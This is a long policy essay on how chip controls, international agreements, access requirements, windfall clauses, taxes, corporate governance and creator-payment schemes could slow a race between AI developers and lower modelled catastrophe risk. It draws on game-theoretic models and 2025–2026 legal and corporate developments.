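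Chip restrictions give American developers a longer lead, but the extra time is valuable only if they use it for safety. In the model, extending the longest possible delay under a common rule from 12 to 19 months lowers the probability of catastrophe from 47 to about 33 percent. Without a common rule, American developers keep racing one another even with the longer lead.

Restrictions also encourage China to make its own chips and to get more out of the ones it has. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that less computing power can mean less safety when only a few firms compete, and this applies to foreign developers too. A country under pressure to catch up may also be less willing to discuss slowing down.

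### Verified agreements between states

An agreement between governments would address the objection directly. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to the United States and China as well as to companies. They cite an open letter in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to back international work on tools for pacing AI.

The tools matter because each side has to know quickly whether the other has stopped. Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* models a race in which stopping is permanent. The outcome there also depends on how much each side trusts the other to behave rationally rather than race whatever happens. If trust is low, both sides always race until disaster strikes. If trust is middling, they may stop at once or race to the end, depending on what each expects. A race between two rational sides becomes very unlikely only when trust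 is high.

When the two sides trust each other only moderately, slightly faster inspections can make an agreement collapse, because each side prefers to wait until it has seen the other stop. Even faster inspections make it worthwhile again to stop immediately. A partly effective inspection system could therefore be worse than it appears.

Growing computing power makes inspection harder every year. Suppose two countries pause at the beginning of Gan's takeoff period but keep installing chips. A country that broke the agreement immediately would need 18 months to finish. After a one-year pause it would need about 11 months, and after two years only six or seven, so inspectors would have much less time to notice and respond. An agreement meant to last would have to limit chips as well as research.

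Governments would also need a way to punish cheaters. Fudenberg and Koh point to proposals by the AI Futures Project and by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, in which governments sustain cooperation by threatening to sabotage or destroy a rival's data centres. Such a threat might deter cheating, but a false alarm could start a conflict between nuclear powers. A milder response is to resume development, but this punishes the cheater only by restarting the race.

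Talks have some political basis. iDNES.cz reports that Trump and Xi Jinping have discussed AI and agreed that safety measures are necessary. Talks could begin with inspections and the exchange of safety research, which are useful even without a limit on speed. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of firms that can change speed, faster progress on safety also makes restraint easier to sustain, because a firm that keeps pace with safety research then gives up less growth.

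## Requiring developers to give others access

A limit on the speed of AI development has to apply to every developer because a lead can be so valuable. An access requirement makes a lead less valuable by making the leading developer let rivals or other outsiders use something it controls. The developer may have to share inputs such as data or computing power, let rival products reach its customers, or give others access to its models and research. Lawmakers and courts created most existing requirements to help smaller competitors, so any effect on AI risk is indirect.

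### How much a head start counts

In Gan's model, the contest sensitivity κ sets how much arriving early improves a developer's odds of winning the prize. Access requirements can lower κ, because rivals that get the leader's data can match its product sooner, and customers who can switch easily need not stay with the company they tried first. The odds depend on κ multiplied by the gap between arrival dates, so a rule that halved every lead would change the odds as much as halving κ.

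The table shows three developers with the prize held at its baseline size.

| Contest | Chance of winning with a one-year lead (%) | Hurdle (% a month) | Research share (%) | Takeoff period (months) | Catastrophe probability (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half as decisive | 44 | 4.5 | 8 | 29 | 49 |
| Baseline | 55 | 8.3 | 50 | 18 | 75 |
| Twice as decisive | 75 | 15.8 | 95 | 15 | 81 |

Halving κ lowers the probability of catastrophe by 26 percentage points, which is more than a third of the reduction from a common rule on speed. Doubling κ raises the probability by only 6 points because developers reach the model's upper limit on research. Nobody knows how much a particular access rule would lower κ.

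Easier switching might increase the reward for getting ahead. Many people use the assistant that came with their phone, whether or not a better one exists. If they could change assistants with one tap, the first developer with a much better model would win them over faster, but would also lose them faster once a rival caught up. Easy switching therefore weakens the race only if rivals catch up. Korinek and Vipra think a leader could use its own AI to stay ahead, in which case easy switching could let it take the whole market more quickly. Switching rules are safer when rivals also get some of the inputs they need to catch up.

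### Google's search data

In August 2024 the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. Its *Final Judgment* (2025) orders Google to share data with "qualified competitors" at marginal cost (the extra cost of supplying it). This includes information about the web pages in Google's index, such as their addresses, when Google last visited them and how likely they are to be spam. It also includes the user data that two of Google's search models rely on. Google does not have to share its algorithms or trained language models, and the order gives competitors no rights to the websites' content.

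AI companies can qualify too. According to Winston & Strawn's *Antitrust Remedies in United States v. Google*, a company must show it will use the data to compete with Google in search or AI. Qualified competitors can also buy ready-made search results from Google for up to 40 percent of their American queries in the first year. That limit falls over five years because the court expects them to build their own search technology.

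The order has been slow to take effect. By May 2026, Google had not had to provide any data because officials had not settled the licence terms or privacy safeguards, according to MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Says Apple Chose Its Search Engine* (2026). At the end of October, the judge was still worried about the delays, as Koenig (2026) reports in *Google Search Judge 'Increasingly Concerned' By Fix Delays*.

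In November, the technical committee that oversees the order told the judge that Google could share search results with AI companies while blocking "grounding", which means using the results to support a model's answers (Koenig's *DOJ Experts Back AI Cos. Getting Syndicated Google Results*). Blocking this use would make the results much less useful to a chatbot. Google wants the appeals court to exclude generative AI companies altogether, arguing that they don't need to "free-ride on Google's success". Both sides have asked for a hearing as early as 9 December, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

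Europe has a similar rule under the Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest online platforms. The European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) announced that Google must start sharing anonymised search data in January 2027, including with AI chatbots that offer search. Google must share the same data it collects to improve its own search services. CNA's *Google asks EU court to suspend order* reports that Google has asked a European court to suspend this order.

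Search data helps a chatbot answer questions about the news or find a restaurant, but it probably has little effect on who first automates AI research, which depends much more on computing power. A duty to share computing power might require Amazon, Google and Microsoft to rent chips to every developer on the terms they offer the developers they partly own. Governments can also subsidise computing power. Either policy could speed up the race as well as make it more even, since extra resources always bring AGI sooner in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model.

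### Rival assistants on Android phones

A developer gains less from a better model if it cannot reach customers. About 60 percent of the EU's mobile users have phones that run Google's Android, and Google's assistant, Gemini, can do things on them that other assistants cannot. On 16 July 2026, the European Commission ordered Google to open 11 Android features to competitors.

The Hacker News' *E.U. Orders Google to Open Android Mic, Camera and Screen* (2026) reports that the order will let rival assistants activate when the user speaks, see the screen, and operate other apps by imitating taps and typing. Certified assistants will also be able to draft emails in Gmail and read and write text messages. Google has until 1 August 2027 to provide most of this, and an extra year to let several assistants listen at once.

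The American judgment also forbids Google from making phone manufacturers install its AI products in return for access to its app store, and limits agreements that make Google's products the default to one year. Sharma (2026), in *Search Remedies in Google Antitrust Case Can Work*, doubts that these limits will achieve much, because Google can still outbid everyone else for the default position. Soon after the judgment, Apple signed a multibillion-dollar deal to build Google's Gemini into Siri.

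Data portability could help customers leave even when the default stays the same. If an assistant has learned somebody's habits over two years, a new one will seem worse at first, however good its model is. A duty to let customers take their chat history and saved preferences with them would reduce this disadvantage.

An order to open a platform does not guarantee that other companies' products will work with it. Mayer Brown reports that 56 formal interoperability requests to one mobile platform had produced no working technical solution. Companies can also withhold a product. MacRumors' *EU Orders Google to Give Rival AI Apps the Same Android Access* (2026) reports that Apple kept its new Siri AI out of the EU because of the same rules. Apple said the rules would give any AI system almost unlimited access to a user's device, while the Commission said Apple had failed to develop a solution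 that met European privacy and security standards.

The security concern is reasonable, since an assistant that can read messages and operate a banking app can do a lot of damage. The Commission therefore lets Google require certification for five of the 11 features. Independent certifiers will assess the assistants for free, but Google decides who can be a certifier. Any app with the user's consent can use the other six features, which include the microphone, the camera and the screen. Google can ask the Commission to move one of these to the restricted list if it shows good cause. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* finds that the final decision leaves Google more control than the Commission's April draft did. Macfarlanes' *The Price Of Being A Gatekeeper* (2026) reports that Google has appealed against the decision.

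One of the six open features is access to the AI models that run on the phone. Other companies' apps can use these models to carry out tasks, so Google has to share a model as well as a way to reach customers. But using a model through a phone is different from receiving a copy of it or learning how Google trained it, and models small enough to run on a phone are far less capable than the most advanced models.

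### If developers published every discovery

Gan considers a much stronger requirement, under which every developer publishes its capability findings immediately. All developers then build on the same knowledge and finish at the same time. Their shared pace depends on z, the average share of computing power they put into research, and each expects a payoff of

exp(−H(z)) × exp(−rT(z)) × (Π/N + B).

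In this payoff, unlike the one in the race, a developer's chance of winning the prize is 1/N however much research it does, so hurrying does not improve its odds.

Publication also removes the externality. Suppose that one of three developers does enough extra research to finish three months sooner on its own. If it keeps its findings secret, it gains all three months. If it publishes them, the average rises by only a third as much, so all three developers finish one month sooner. The extra research adds the same hazard either way, but the developer now gets a third of the time in return. Its share of the hazard from a month's hurry was V/N and its gain was r. With publication, the gain falls to r/N, so it stops when

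V/N = r/N, or **V = r**.

This is the same hurdle as under a common rule on speed, so the probability of catastrophe would again fall to 6 percent, but without anyone ordering developers to slow down.

Companies often object that sharing discoveries destroys the reason to invest in them. That is a serious drawback in most industries, but here the policy works by reducing the incentive to invest. The policy would also discourage useful research, and each developer could leave most of the remaining research to the others, because the result determines only their average effort.

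### Late, private and foreign findings

Publication works this well only if it is immediate. If developers could publish six months late, one of them could keep a six-month head start, which would raise its chance of winning from 33 to 44 percent in the baseline. But even an honest developer needs some time to check a result and write it up.

A developer also gains by reading everything its rivals publish while keeping its own best ideas private. Regulators would struggle to stop this because they cannot demand discoveries they don't know about. Evaluators inside the companies might notice some of what is withheld, but they could miss a useful training trick, which can be a few lines of code or a tip passed between engineers in conversation.

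Partial publication could even speed up the race. Gan assumes that three developers who pool their research advance no faster than one of them would alone. If their discoveries added up instead, and they kept putting half of their computing power into research, the takeoff period would fall from 18 to about 12.5 months, according to the formulas. Developers would cut back on research if all findings were published, but they might not if enough findings stayed private.

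Gan's model doesn't account for foreign developers, who can read the findings too. The AI Futures Project's estimate that China would need about a year to catch up assumes that American developers keep some of their knowledge to themselves. Publishing everything could use up much of that time, which the United States might otherwise spend on safety. Sharing findings only among American companies would avoid this if they could keep the findings secret, but that becomes harder as more people know them.

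A requirement to publish only safety findings would have fewer of these drawbacks. Developers would still compete, but they could learn from one another's safety work. If this doubled the knowledge they gained from each month of safety work, the probability of catastrophe in Gan's model would fall from 75 to 44 percent, even though developers would then race as fast as the model allows. That is a larger reduction than halving κ would produce. However, sharing might not double the rate of learning, because companies may already be studying the same problems, or their AI models may differ so much that one company's solution does not work for another.

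### Anthropic's Mythos model

Gan's model covers the hazard from AI systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend. It leaves out people who deliberately use AI to cause harm, who can benefit from wider access. Anthropic faced this problem in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at breaking into software.

According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the problem. The model found nearly all the flaws without human guidance and often worked out how to exploit them.

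Anthropic decided not to release the model to the public. It gave access through a programme called Project Glasswing to companies such as Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. The aim was for them to find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use, after which participants would pay.

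Security was a good reason for the delay. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, Anthropic reported that it and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and that checking and repairing them had become slower than finding them. An attacker needs only one unrepaired flaw, and a public release in April would have let attackers search for the same flaws while most were still open.

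In April, Madhavi Singh argued in the online publication ProMarket that the project might violate section 1 of the Sherman Act. Google could use Mythos to secure its browser, while companies with competing browsers could not. CrowdStrike, a large security company, had access that its smaller competitors lacked. Singh also worried about the technical information members would share with each other, and thought it unclear how Anthropic had decided which companies ran critical infrastructure.

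Singh recalled that OpenAI once described its GPT-2 model as possibly too dangerous to release, and that the large-scale harms it feared did not follow after the release. Scepticism about such warnings is healthy, but the evidence for Mythos is stronger because it includes more than a forecast. Software maintainers have repaired the flaws that Anthropic described in detail.

The legal objection is weaker if Anthropic chose the participants by itself, because a supplier is freer to choose its customers than competitors are to agree on whom to exclude. But the participants gain a commercial advantage either way. A browser company that gets a two-month head start on repairs can advertise a safer product, and customers who switch to it may not return when a competitor catches up.

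Anthropic has since widened access. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced in June that about 150 more organisations would join. In October the company replaced the arrangement with three levels of access that security teams can apply for. This answers part of the objection, because a small security company no longer needs an invitation. But Anthropic still judges the applications, and some applicants may compete with its partners or investors.

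Singh proposed that the participants ask the Justice Department for a business-review letter, which could limit how long they had exclusive access and what they used the model for. The department issued such letters quickly during the COVID-19 pandemic, when medical suppliers wanted to cooperate. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body might eventually run large security projects of this kind.

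An outside body could also decide who gets early access, using published criteria and a deadline for reviewing each restriction. Competitors that met the security conditions would then have the same chance of access as Anthropic's partners. The European search-data order already contains a version of this compromise, because it lets Google check whether a recipient poses a serious security risk before sharing any data. However, Google makes this first assessment even though it has the most to lose from sharing.

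Conditions like these work only while the developer controls the model. If it had to publish the weights, the internal values that anyone with enough computing power can use to run the model, it could not take them back from anyone who misused them. Having to publish capability findings would be less immediately dangerous, because readers would still need to train a model, but it would help the next developer build a similar one. The kind of openness that most weakens the race between developers is therefore also the least effective at preventing misuse.

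### Do access rules create more racers?

A company that can get data, chips and customers from its competitors may enter a race it would otherwise have avoided. The American judgment encourages this in search by gradually reducing how many of Google's results a competitor may use. Sharma notes that the order supplies only a small part of what a search engine needs, so newcomers still have to invest heavily.

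Gan's formulas can be used to compare the danger from extra developers with the benefit of a less decisive contest. The table shows the probability of catastrophe if the prize stays the same size.

| Developers | Baseline contest (%) | Contest half as decisive (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75 | 49 |
| 4 | 81 | 59 |
| 5 | 81 | 66 |

An access rule that halved κ would still reduce the risk if it attracted two more developers. The hurdle would not return to its original level until there were seven developers. But a rule that attracted a fourth developer would have to lower κ by about a quarter just to keep the hurdle unchanged.

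The rules for Android and Google's search data may attract few new frontier developers, because they would likely benefit mainly companies that already train frontier models, such as OpenAI, and companies that build assistants on somebody else's model. The extra revenue could still help a struggling developer keep training frontier models. Access to computing power and research findings would probably attract more newcomers, because a company needs both to train its own frontier model.

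## Limiting what the winner can keep

Access requirements reduce the advantage of a head start, while other policies make winning the race less valuable. Under a windfall clause, a developer promises to give away part of any enormous profits it makes. An excess-profits tax applies only to profits above a normal level. A public stake gives a government or public fund shares in developers, and a cap limits what their investors may earn. Supporters of these policies mostly want to spread the wealth from AI more widely. Whether a policy would also slow the race depends on which of a developer's gains it takes, and some versions would not slow it at all.

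### Taking two-thirds of everything, or of the prize alone

In Gan's baseline, the hurdle is 8.3 percent a month, of which 7.5 percentage points come from the contest for the prize. That part is proportional to π, the prize's share of the industry's total value. The prize is worth 3B and each of the three developers also has a stake of B, so π is 3B/(3B + 3B), or 0.5.

Gan does not model a tax, so applying the formula to one is an inference. Suppose a government takes two-thirds of everything a developer ends up with. The prize falls from 3B to B and each stake from B to B/3. π is then B/(B + B), which is still 0.5, so the race goes on as before. The tax reduces what each developer could gain by hurrying and what it could lose in a catastrophe by the same proportion.

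If the government takes two-thirds of the prize and leaves the stakes unchanged, π falls to B/(B + 3B), or 0.25. The hurdle is then 0.75 + 3.75 = 4.5 percent. In Gan's results for a prize share of 0.25, research gets 8.4 percent of computing power and the probability of catastrophe is 48.7 percent, about the same as when the advantage of a head start is halved.

| What the charge takes | Prize left | Stake left | π | Hurdle (% a month) | Research share (%) | Catastrophe probability (%) |
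|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3B | B | 0.5 | 8.3 | 50 | 75 |
| Two-thirds of both | B | B/3 | 0.5 | 8.3 | 50 | 75 |
| Two-thirds of the prize | B | B | 0.25 | 4.5 | 8.4 | 49 |
| The whole prize | 0 | B | 0 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 12 |
| Two-thirds of the stake | 3B | B/3 | 0.75 | 12.0 | 95 | 81 |

Nobody would propose the policy in the last row, but a badly enforced tax could have a similar effect. If developers paid tax on their ordinary profits at home while the winner moved its extra profits to a low-tax country, the tax would speed up the race.

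The model leaves out investment, entry and relocation. Computing power in the model grows at the same rate however little investors expect to earn. A smaller prize would probably attract less money and fewer new developers, which should slow the race further. But a developer could also move abroad, or lose ground to foreign rivals that could still keep the whole prize.

### The original windfall clause

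The philosopher Nick Bostrom first suggested the idea in the book *Superintelligence*, according to the EA Forum's *Windfall Clause*. *The Windfall Clause* by O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) developed it into a contract that companies could sign voluntarily. Its main aims did not include slowing a race; they were to help people who lose their jobs to AI, limit inequality, make the economic transition less turbulent, and let companies show that they meant their promises about benefiting humanity.

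What a company owes depends on its annual profits as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. The rates work like income tax brackets:

| Profits as a share of gross world product | Share of profits in this bracket that the company gives away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

Apple's profits in 2018 were about 0.06 percent of gross world product, so it would have owed nothing. O'Keefe and colleagues found no company in history that would have reached the third bracket. In their example, a company that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when gross world product is $268 trillion, gives away $488 billion.

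That is an enormous donation, but less than a tenth of the company's profits. Suppose the winner earned four times as much as each loser, as in Gan's baseline. Each loser would earn $1.25 trillion and give away about $10 billion, and the hurdle would fall only from 8.3 to 7.8 percent. The rates would have to be well above these to slow the race much. O'Keefe and colleagues deliberately kept their rates moderate so that signatories could compete with companies that had not signed.

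O'Keefe and colleagues' legal argument also relies on the low expected cost. American directors have to act in the company's interest, and a court might object to a donation of $488 billion. But if a company in 2019 had a 1 percent chance of owing that sum every year from 2060, the promise would have cost it only about $650 million in present value. They compare this with a stock option, which looks reasonable on the day a company grants it even if it later pays out billions. As the windfall becomes more likely, the argument weakens and companies become less willing to sign. They therefore regarded the project as urgent in 2020, and such a promise would now cost the leading AI companies much more.

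### When a windfall clause makes a race safer

Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, added the clause to Armstrong and colleagues' game, in which e measures how bad a rival's victory is compared with a disaster. The winner now gives away a share τ of the prize. A second number, d, measures how a firm feels about the donation. At d = 0 it values the donated money as much as its own profit, and at d = 1 the donation is worth nothing to it. For the firms' choice of precautions, the clause has the same effect as multiplying e by

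(1 − τ)/(1 − τd).

If two firms know each other's capabilities, with e = 1 and μ = 2, the chance of disaster without a clause is 42 percent. If the winner must donate half of the prize and d is 0.2, the multiplier is 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. The chance of disaster falls to 25 percent, and each firm's expected payoff rises from 0.29 to 0.49 because the prize is more likely to survive. If the winner must donate everything, both firms take every precaution and each has an expected payoff of 0.8. Selfish firms would therefore sign if d is below about 0.7. In a more dangerous race, they would sign even if they valued the donations less.

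However, if the firms place no value on the donations, the multiplier is 1 for any pledge short of the whole prize, and the clause does nothing for safety. It then acts like the proportional charge. Because the game has no separate stake, a donation that nobody values lowers every payoff by the same percentage. The clause improves safety by giving the loser something it values, such as a cure for a disease, when its rival wins.

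Gan's formula gives a similar result. If a fund collected two-thirds of the prize and divided it equally among all three developers, the hurdle would fall from 4.5 percent to about 3.3 percent, and the probability of catastrophe from 49 percent to about 38 percent, because every developer would have more to lose in a catastrophe. But a policy that gives the proceeds back to AI companies would be hard to defend to the public, which is supposed to benefit from the windfall.

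Bova and colleagues also assume that every competitor signs. They suggest a contract that takes effect only once all of them have signed, which protects the first to sign but lets a single company block it. A firm far enough ahead to take every precaution and still win has no reason to agree, but a less secure leader often would. If d is again 0.2 and that leader would otherwise take 60 percent of the possible precautions, pledging 45 percent of the prize is enough to make taking all of them its best choice.

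The model also assumes that the winner pays the donation. During the race, firms seldom want to abandon the clause because they would lose its protection against disaster. Once a company has won safely, though, it no longer benefits from that protection and would only lose money by donating, so enforcement depends entirely on the courts.

### Where excess profits begin

A tax does not require persuading every company to sign. But a flat corporate tax takes roughly the same percentage of profit from winners and losers, so by this reasoning it would hardly affect the race. The 2026 proposals to tax computing power or tokens do not specifically target the prize either. A market leader that can charge more per token would pay a smaller share of its profit than its competitors, so a token tax might raise π slightly.

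An excess-profits tax comes closer, if the government can tell at what level of profit the prize begins. Suppose each loser has B before tax, the winner has 4B, and the tax takes two-thirds of everything above a threshold. If the threshold is B, the tax falls only on the prize and the hurdle is 4.5 percent. If the threshold is half of B, losers pay too, and the hurdle is 5.8 percent. If it is twice B, the winner keeps more of the prize, and the hurdle is 6.1 percent. Setting the threshold too low or too high weakens the effect, but even these large errors leave the hurdle well below 8.3 percent.

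Officials would have to choose the threshold before anybody knew what a normal profit in the industry was. The windfall clause's threshold is easier to check because it uses published profits and world output, but it is so high that a company could win a very valuable lead without reaching it. Developers slow down only if they expect the tax while they are still racing, so a legislature that passes it after one company has won is too late. By then the winner would also have a great deal of money to lobby against it.

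O'Keefe and colleagues accept that taxes have more democratic legitimacy than private donations and might achieve better compliance. They favour the clause partly because a national tax mostly benefits citizens of the country that collects it, while a clause could pay people anywhere. They would let a well-designed global tax replace the clause. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019), a shorter version of the proposal, adds that sharing the money internationally could make countries' competition for the benefits of AI less hostile. If so, the clause might also ease the race between states, which a national tax would not.

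### Shares in public hands

A public stake gives citizens part of the profits without a new tax. O'Keefe and colleagues discuss a fund that would buy shares in AI companies, pay everyone dividends, and let everyone vote on how to use the shares. The fund would receive money from the beginning, whereas a windfall clause might never pay anything.

A shareholding without influence over the company is another proportional charge. If a public fund owns 20 percent of every developer, private owners keep 80 percent of the prize and 80 percent of the stake, so π does not change. The result could be different if the fund had enough votes to set the developers' speed. An owner with equal holdings in all three would not care which one won and would have no reason to let them race, so it would choose what Gan calls the common rule.

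The fund could also use the same power to stop the companies from competing on price. O'Keefe and colleagues expect antitrust scrutiny of any fund that actively manages large stakes in several competing AI companies. Buying the shares would be extremely expensive, and companies can use a defence called a poison pill to stop a buyer at 10 or 15 percent. The share structure of Alphabet, Google's parent company, would make buying control impossible. A government could take shares by law, but in the United States it might have to pay full compensation. A government that earned billions from a leading developer might also hesitate to order that developer to slow down.

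### OpenAI's cap and Anthropic's special shares

OpenAI limited its investors' profits in 2019, when it changed from a non-profit into a "capped-profit" company to raise money for computing power. According to the newsletter Market Memo, early investors could earn at most 100 times what they had put in, and the non-profit would receive anything beyond that.

The cap limited only very large returns. Ignoring later share issues, an investor who bought shares when a company was worth $1 billion would reach a hundredfold return at about $100 billion, but one who bought at $100 billion would reach it only at $10 trillion. Returns above the cap went to the non-profit that controlled OpenAI, so the organisation as a whole still gained from winning. The reported cuts to safety testing in April 2025 came while the cap was in force, which suggests that the cap did not remove the pressure to hurry.

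OpenAI dropped the cap in October 2025. According to Market Memo, investors found it too complicated and wanted shares they could easily sell. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI finished converting that month into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. This duty does not limit what shareholders can earn. If a company can remove a cap when it needs more capital, the cap is least likely to survive in an expensive race, which is when it would matter most.

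Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, but it limits investors' control instead of their returns. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains the structure described in Anthropic's October 2026 filing for a stock market listing. An independent body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects and can remove a majority of the board. A special share gives the seven founders 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters. Neither the trust's shares nor the founders' special share carries any right to profits. In the filing, Anthropic warns investors that it may delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its mission.

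This arrangement can stop impatient shareholders from replacing directors who decide to slow down, but it does not make winning less profitable. The founders and employees together can overrule the trust, as Zvi points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Zvi also interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic will not pace its development alone, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to use AI to build better AI. So the people in control may care about more than profit and still feel that they have to race.

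In a new paper, Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard question whether such guardians of a mission work at all. Fortune, which describes the paper, counts only three companies that have ever given guardians power over investors. One arrangement failed badly, another has broken down once, and Anthropic's is the third. Three cases are too few to establish a failure rate, but they give little reason to rely on guardians alone. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that once most of Anthropic's founders have left, its directors will serve staggered three-year terms, which make a hostile takeover harder.

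The founders have also pledged 80 percent of their equity to charity, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. The pledge is very generous, but it applies whether Anthropic leads the market or comes third. If a founder cared only about personal wealth, it would reduce what they could gain and what they could lose by the same percentage, leaving their incentive to hurry unchanged. A founder who cares about the charities may be keener to win, because winning would give the charities more.

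### Power, prestige and a winner too strong to sue

The founders would keep their 50.1 percent of the votes after giving the money away. Some people may value control over a very capable AI, or the fame of having built it first, more than the profits, and a government cannot tax away two-thirds of either. If half of the prize in Gan's baseline were power and prestige, a two-thirds charge on the other half would lower the hurdle only to 6.8 percent, instead of 4.5. Bova and colleagues' model has the same limitation, because it assumes that the winner can divide the prize and hand part of it over. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that their clause shares the profits from advanced AI but leaves control of it in private hands.

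Collecting the money could be difficult too. A company might move profits to a subsidiary, pay them out as dividends, or sell its best AI to a company that had not signed. O'Keefe and colleagues have fairly good answers to these tricks. The contract can cover the whole corporate group, company law requires a company to allow for its debts before paying dividends, and the price of the AI would count as profit. They are less confident about a company that refuses to pay. A signatory that owed a windfall would be one of the most powerful organisations in the world and might bribe or threaten officials, or use its AI to outmatch its opponents in court. They suggest, among other things, giving the recipients access to any AI that would help the company in a lawsuit.

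Investors may also prefer companies that have not signed. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest giving the recipients shares instead of cash, and letting new investors collect their returns first. This would help a signatory raise money, but it would also protect part of the prize for the investors who fund the race. They concede that a clause may not be worth pursuing if it cannot avoid creating bad incentives. A tax on every developer in a country removes the advantage of refusing to sign, though a developer that expects to win can still leave the country before the tax takes effect.

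## Paying creators whose work trains AI

Windfall clauses and excess-profits taxes take money from a developer after it has succeeded. Writers, musicians and publishers make an earlier claim, because developers train AI models on their work and most of these creators have received nothing for it. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Remuneration for use of works in text and data mining*, the debate is moving from whether developers should pay to how.

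Most people who propose payment schemes argue from fairness and do not mention accidents or loss of control. A scheme could still affect the race between AI developers if it made training slower or more expensive, or if it let outsiders see more of what developers do.

### When a developer needs permission

Creators can charge developers for training on their work only if training without permission is illegal. American law allows "fair use", which covers some copying that turns a work into something new. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that Anthropic's use of books to train its Claude models was fair use. He also allowed the company's scanning of millions of printed books it had bought. But he found that Anthropic had infringed copyright by keeping more than 7 million pirated books in a central library.

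Anthropic settled the case for $1.5 billion, and another federal judge gave final approval in July 2026. The company will pay about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books, and authors or publishers have claimed about 91 percent of them (AP, 2026). A trial could have led to damages in the hundreds of billions of dollars, according to *US judge approves Anthropic’s $1.5 billion settlement of copyright lawsuit* (The Indian Express). About 350 authors left the settlement, some hoping to win more on their own (*Judge approves Anthropic's $1.5-billion settlement with authors*, Los Angeles Times, 2026).

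Anthropic paid authors because it had pirated their books, not because it had trained AI on them. Under Judge Alsup's ruling, a developer that buys one copy of a novel and scans it can train on it without paying the author anything more. Other judges do not have to follow that ruling, and dozens of similar cases are in the courts.

In December 2024, the British government proposed letting AI developers train on any work whose owner had not opted out. Of the 10,112 respondents to its online survey, 88 percent wanted developers to need a licence in every case and 3 percent supported the proposal. On 18 March 2026, Technology Secretary Liz Kendall said the government no longer favoured the proposal. But ministers have not formally ruled out a copyright exception for commercial AI, according to News Anyway, and many people in the creative industries think this uncertainty has held back licensing.

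### Individual licences

In the simplest arrangement, a developer pays a publisher, record label or newspaper to use its catalogue, and that company passes part of the fee on to the creators. How much each creator gets depends on their contract, which they may have signed long before AI licensing existed.

Clementine Collett of the University of Cambridge interviewed 19 representatives of British creative industry bodies about these deals. HarperCollins is rumoured to ask authors for permission and split the fee equally with them, while Bloomsbury reportedly offers 20 percent to authors who agree. A few other publishers reportedly earn millions without letting authors refuse. Some writers found only vague or anonymous entries on their royalty statements, so they could not tell what a developer had paid for their work.

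Most creators receive no royalties for AI training. One novel among millions makes almost no difference to a model, so a developer can do without any particular author. Open Future's *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026), a proposal from a European policy group, observes that the largest developers make deals with the largest rightholders and leave out nearly everyone else. APRA AMCOS, which licenses music in Australia, says no major AI platform has asked it for a licence in four years, according to IBTimes UK's *Australia Weighs the AI Copyright Exemption Britain Scrapped* (2026).

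*Copyright, Learnright, and Fair Use* proposes a new exclusive right to license works for AI training and expects the market to set a reasonable share of the revenue for rights holders. The new right would make clear that developers need permission. It would help authors less if their publishers own the right or if developers can easily replace their work.

### Collective licences and opt-outs

Creators can bargain better through a collecting society, which licenses all its members' works and divides the money among them. Radio stations have paid for music this way for decades. A station can report which songs it played, but nobody can reliably work out how much each of a hundred million texts contributed to a chatbot's answer, so a society has to divide the money by some rough measure. Famous authors get most of it if the measure is sales, while counting words in the training data could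 pay people who write long forum posts more than poets.

An ordinary collective licence covers only the society's members. An extended one also covers people in the same field who never joined, unless they opt out. Developers then no longer have to find every owner, but the society still has to find the owners to pay them. This is difficult because many works are anonymous or out of print, or have owners who died without clear heirs.

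Australia is considering something similar. In September 2026 a senator tabled leaked government slides with two options, described in Information Age's *Government's secret AI copyright proposals exposed* (2026). Both would let developers train on material that its owners had not digitally protected. Under the first, developers would sign deals with collecting societies and other rightholder organisations, which could also license the work of non-members in the same industry. Under the second, developers could use everything unprotected once they had made deals with enough rights companies, so they could pay a few large companies without owing anyone else anything.

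A parliamentary committee recommended on 24 November that the government make it "easier and fairer" for creators to get paid. Bansal (2026) points out in *AI is learning from creators' work* that the committee did not say how the payments would work. Draft legislation is due in early 2027.

A 2019 European Union directive lets companies copy works for text and data mining (automated analysis of large collections) unless the owner has opted out. For online works, the opt-out must be machine-readable. A songwriter can put such a notice on her own website, but not on every copy of her lyrics that fans have posted elsewhere. In a March 2026 resolution, the European Parliament asked for voluntary collective licences and proposed that the EU's intellectual property office keep a list of works that developers may not use (summarised in the European Parliament's *Copyright and generative artificial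 intelligence*).

Germany's government went further in November, calling for developers to pay when their services generate text, music or video that competes with human work, regardless of what they paid for training. According to dpa-AFX's *Bundesregierung will KI-Anbieter zur Kasse bitten* (2026), collecting societies would distribute the money, but only to rightholders who let developers train on their work for free. Those who object could still negotiate their own licences. A large newspaper could realistically choose either option, but an unknown illustrator who objected would probably never sell a licence, though she would keep control of her drawings.

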